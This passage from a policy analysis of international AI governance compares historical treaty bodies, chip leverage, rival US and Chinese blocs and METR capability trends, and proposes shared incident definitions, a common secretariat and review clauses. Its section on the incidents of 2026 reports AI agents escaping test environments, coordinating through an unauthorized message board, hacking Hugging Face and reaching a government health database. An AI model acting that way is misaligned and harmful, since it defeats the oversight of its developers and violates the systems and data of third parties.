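| Sponsor | Easier if the states that matter most want the body | Finland, Norway, Singapore, France and others in favour of more oversight, United States opposed to global governance |
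| Body to build on | A shared secretariat makes a merger cheap | Several secretariats and a testing network, but no shared office |
| Cost of staying out | Access to markets or supplies can bring in reluctant states | Advanced chips could serve this purpose, but nobody has tied them to a global agreement |
| Ability to verify | Inspectors need something they can find and count | Possible for large groups of chips, much harder for copied software |

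The lack of a powerful sponsor is the most serious gap. Governments adopted the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs despite American opposition, and the United States joined six years later. But most countries that grew or manufactured drugs had taken part in the negotiations. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

The United States could also do more than any other country to pressure holdouts to join, because it already restricts exports of advanced chips. In the trade talks, the United States and Europe used access to their markets to bring other countries into an organization that the two of them wanted. A group led by Finland and Singapore has nothing comparable to withhold.

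### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of their testing environments. They coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation cites this account from the UN's scientific panel. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

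These incidents affected the debate. The Finnish President's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) opens by referring to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's UN General Debate, compared with five statements four years earlier. The United States and China also made a narrow agreement on AI incidents.

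But the US government did not change its mind about a global body. Kratsios had delivered much the same message to the Council in September 2025, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, and the administration had rejected a global framework again in June 2026. Britain's position seems to have shifted a little. In 2025 its deputy prime minister told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to a United Nations record. A year later its foreign secretary said that countries could gain the full benefits of AI only with regulation. The incidents may have encouraged governments that were already worried without persuading the United States, which mattered most.

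The United States may also see less need for an international body because it can act alone. The US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Because users in other countries lost access, their governments have a reason to want a say in such decisions, but the United States has a reason to keep making them alone.

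It is too early to conclude that the Hugging Face attack will not lead governments to create a standing body. Only about five months have passed, and the G20 took more than six after Lehman's collapse to create the Financial Stability Board. So far governments have responded much as they did to earlier shocks, with meetings, declarations and a channel for warnings, none of which required ratification. If they have still created no standing body by the end of 2027, that will be better evidence that incidents on this scale are not enough to centralize the regime.

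### Rival blocs

The United States and China are also building separate groups. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an American official, promoted "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies at a summit in Washington in June 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents China's World AI Cooperation Organization as a response to calls from developing countries. As each group gains members and staff, more people will have an interest in keeping the groups separate.

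Rival powers can still join a common body. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA and later worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though only once both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. One study in Hatz's review argues that a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see the benefits of mutual restraint, and that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead.

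That warning applies to Belfield's chip treaty. If American and allied companies controlled the chip supply, China could see the treaty much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Chinese membership of the agency might help, but only if China had a real say in certification and could be confident of getting chips once it complied.

Hatz also reviews a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technologies required more trust, because each side risked exposing secrets when it shared information. This suggests starting with brief incident notices and leaving joint work on the inner workings of advanced models until later. The American and Chinese governments have begun at roughly the first step.

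### Private developers

Private companies make many of the important decisions about AI, such as what to build, how fast, with which safeguards, and when to release it. Chesterman points out that governments treated these companies carefully in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The governments committed to making their own digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

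Companies were an obstacle in earlier regimes too. Marconi's contracts led Italy to delay ratifying the radio convention of 1906, and American telegraph companies helped defeat the merger plan of 1920. Governments worked around such obstacles by letting countries exempt some stations or sign only some of the regulations. The Financial Action Task Force went further and made private banks part of its enforcement. So private ownership does not have to prevent a central regime, as long as the companies' home governments want one.

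Some of those governments have the necessary power. American export controls have limited who can buy advanced chips. But Chesterman also describes how quickly policy can change. In January 2025, the Biden administration restricted exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips.

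AI companies have asked for common rules. At the Security Council, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for rapid incident reporting and shared standards for measuring capabilities and risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted systems that let states verify one another's commitments, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents did.

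Chesterman is sceptical of such requests, because technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. Delangue's idea would be a good test because it is precise and would force developers to reveal details they would probably prefer to keep private.

### The pace of AI and the pace of treaties

In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

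Dividing the length of earlier negotiations by 3.6 months gives a rough idea of how much AI might change while governments set up a new body.

| Episode | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon if the trend held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident to two IAEA conventions, 1986 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Lehman's failure to the Financial Stability Board, 2008–09 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 times |
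| Signing of the WHO constitution to its entry into force, 1946–48 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 52 times |
| Atoms for Peace speech to the IAEA Statute's entry into force, 1953–57 | 43.7 | 12.1 | About 4,500 times |
| Uruguay Round of trade talks, 1986–94 | 91 | 25.3 | About 41 million times |

If AI governance centralized at the pace of the Financial Stability Board, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 96 hours, or 12 working days. At the IAEA's pace, it would grow to about 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work. The last row is best read as a reason to distrust the method, since no one can sensibly project a trend through 25 doublings. The median lag of the nine consolidations, 20 years, would require projecting through about 67 doublings.

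The figures do not measure danger. A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as risky, and progress on software tasks may not carry over to other work. The trend could also slow. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, the time horizon would still double about six times in the IAEA's 44 months, a 67-fold increase.

The two best-known cases are also not directly comparable. The G20 was enlarging an existing forum and needed no ratification, whereas the IAEA was new and needed a treaty. A summit could perhaps expand an existing network within seven months of a crisis, but the cases do not show that a new AI agency could open that quickly.

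Even so, the calculation shows a weakness in the plan to centralize later. If governments waited for a clear disaster before negotiating a treaty, then by the time it took effect, AI systems would probably be very different from those its drafters had in mind. Governments could reduce this problem by doing some of the slow work before a disaster and by making the rules easy to revise.

### Choices that keep centralization possible

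**Shared incident definitions.** Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment, reads files on another company's server and changes nothing. One government might record this as a security breach, another as a near miss, and a third might not record it. Nobody could compare their yearly totals or tell whether the problem was getting worse. At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Governments could agree on both without deciding who should regulate AI.

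The drug regime is the best evidence that a loose regime can centralize later. Governments reported their drug trade in a common form from the 1920s, which later let a single board compare imports with estimates and spot an excess. The Chernobyl conventions also show that governments can agree quickly on a duty to warn. But reporting does not automatically lead to stronger powers. The Paris health office collected and circulated information for decades without gaining any authority over its members.

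**A common secretariat.** The shared office in Bern made it easier to merge the telegraph and radio unions, and a joint staff made it easier to merge the two drug boards. The environmental treaties have separate secretariats, which has made them harder to merge.

For AI, one small office could serve the summits, the testing network and a register of incidents. It could keep separate accounts for each, as the Bern bureau did, so that a government would pay only for the work it had joined. The OECD could host the office and has experienced staff, but China is not a member. Switzerland supervised the Bern bureau on behalf of all the members, and both blocs might find a similar arrangement easier to accept. The office could still grow for decades without a treaty or much authority, as the OSCE's secretariat has.

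**Review clauses.** Scholefield and colleagues list proposals for international limits that start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations per trained model, a 10,000-fold range. Better algorithms will let developers do more with less computing power, so any fixed number will go out of date. One proposal would have governments review the limit once a year. By METR's trend, time horizons would grow about tenfold between reviews. Other researchers have suggested a review every couple of months, which would reduce the growth between reviews to about 50 per cent.

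Frequent reviews are practical only if officials can change the rules without a new treaty. Telegraph officials could do so from 1875, when governments moved the details out of the convention and into regulations. The IAEA's Board extended its safeguards from small reactors to large ones within three years, and WHO regulations bind every member that does not opt out. GATT members, by contrast, found their agreement almost impossible to amend. A review clause would add little if it only required governments to meet and let any one of them block a change.

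Singapore's idea of a framework convention would give governments a legal basis and a regular meeting before they agreed on detailed limits. The IAEA's history supports this order. Its 1957 Statute placed few inspection duties on members but created a body that could take on much more once the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Similarly, the Madrid convention of 1932 worked because governments could accept general duties without signing every set of regulations.

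Governments might never agree on the details, though. The Biological Weapons Convention set out a general ban in 1972 and still has no inspectors. The UN's climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, but Cihon and colleagues note that the protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. An AI convention would have a better chance if it named the subjects of its first protocols, set a date for negotiating them, and let each take effect after a modest number of ratifications, as the Single Convention did. No single country could then block a protocol by staying out.
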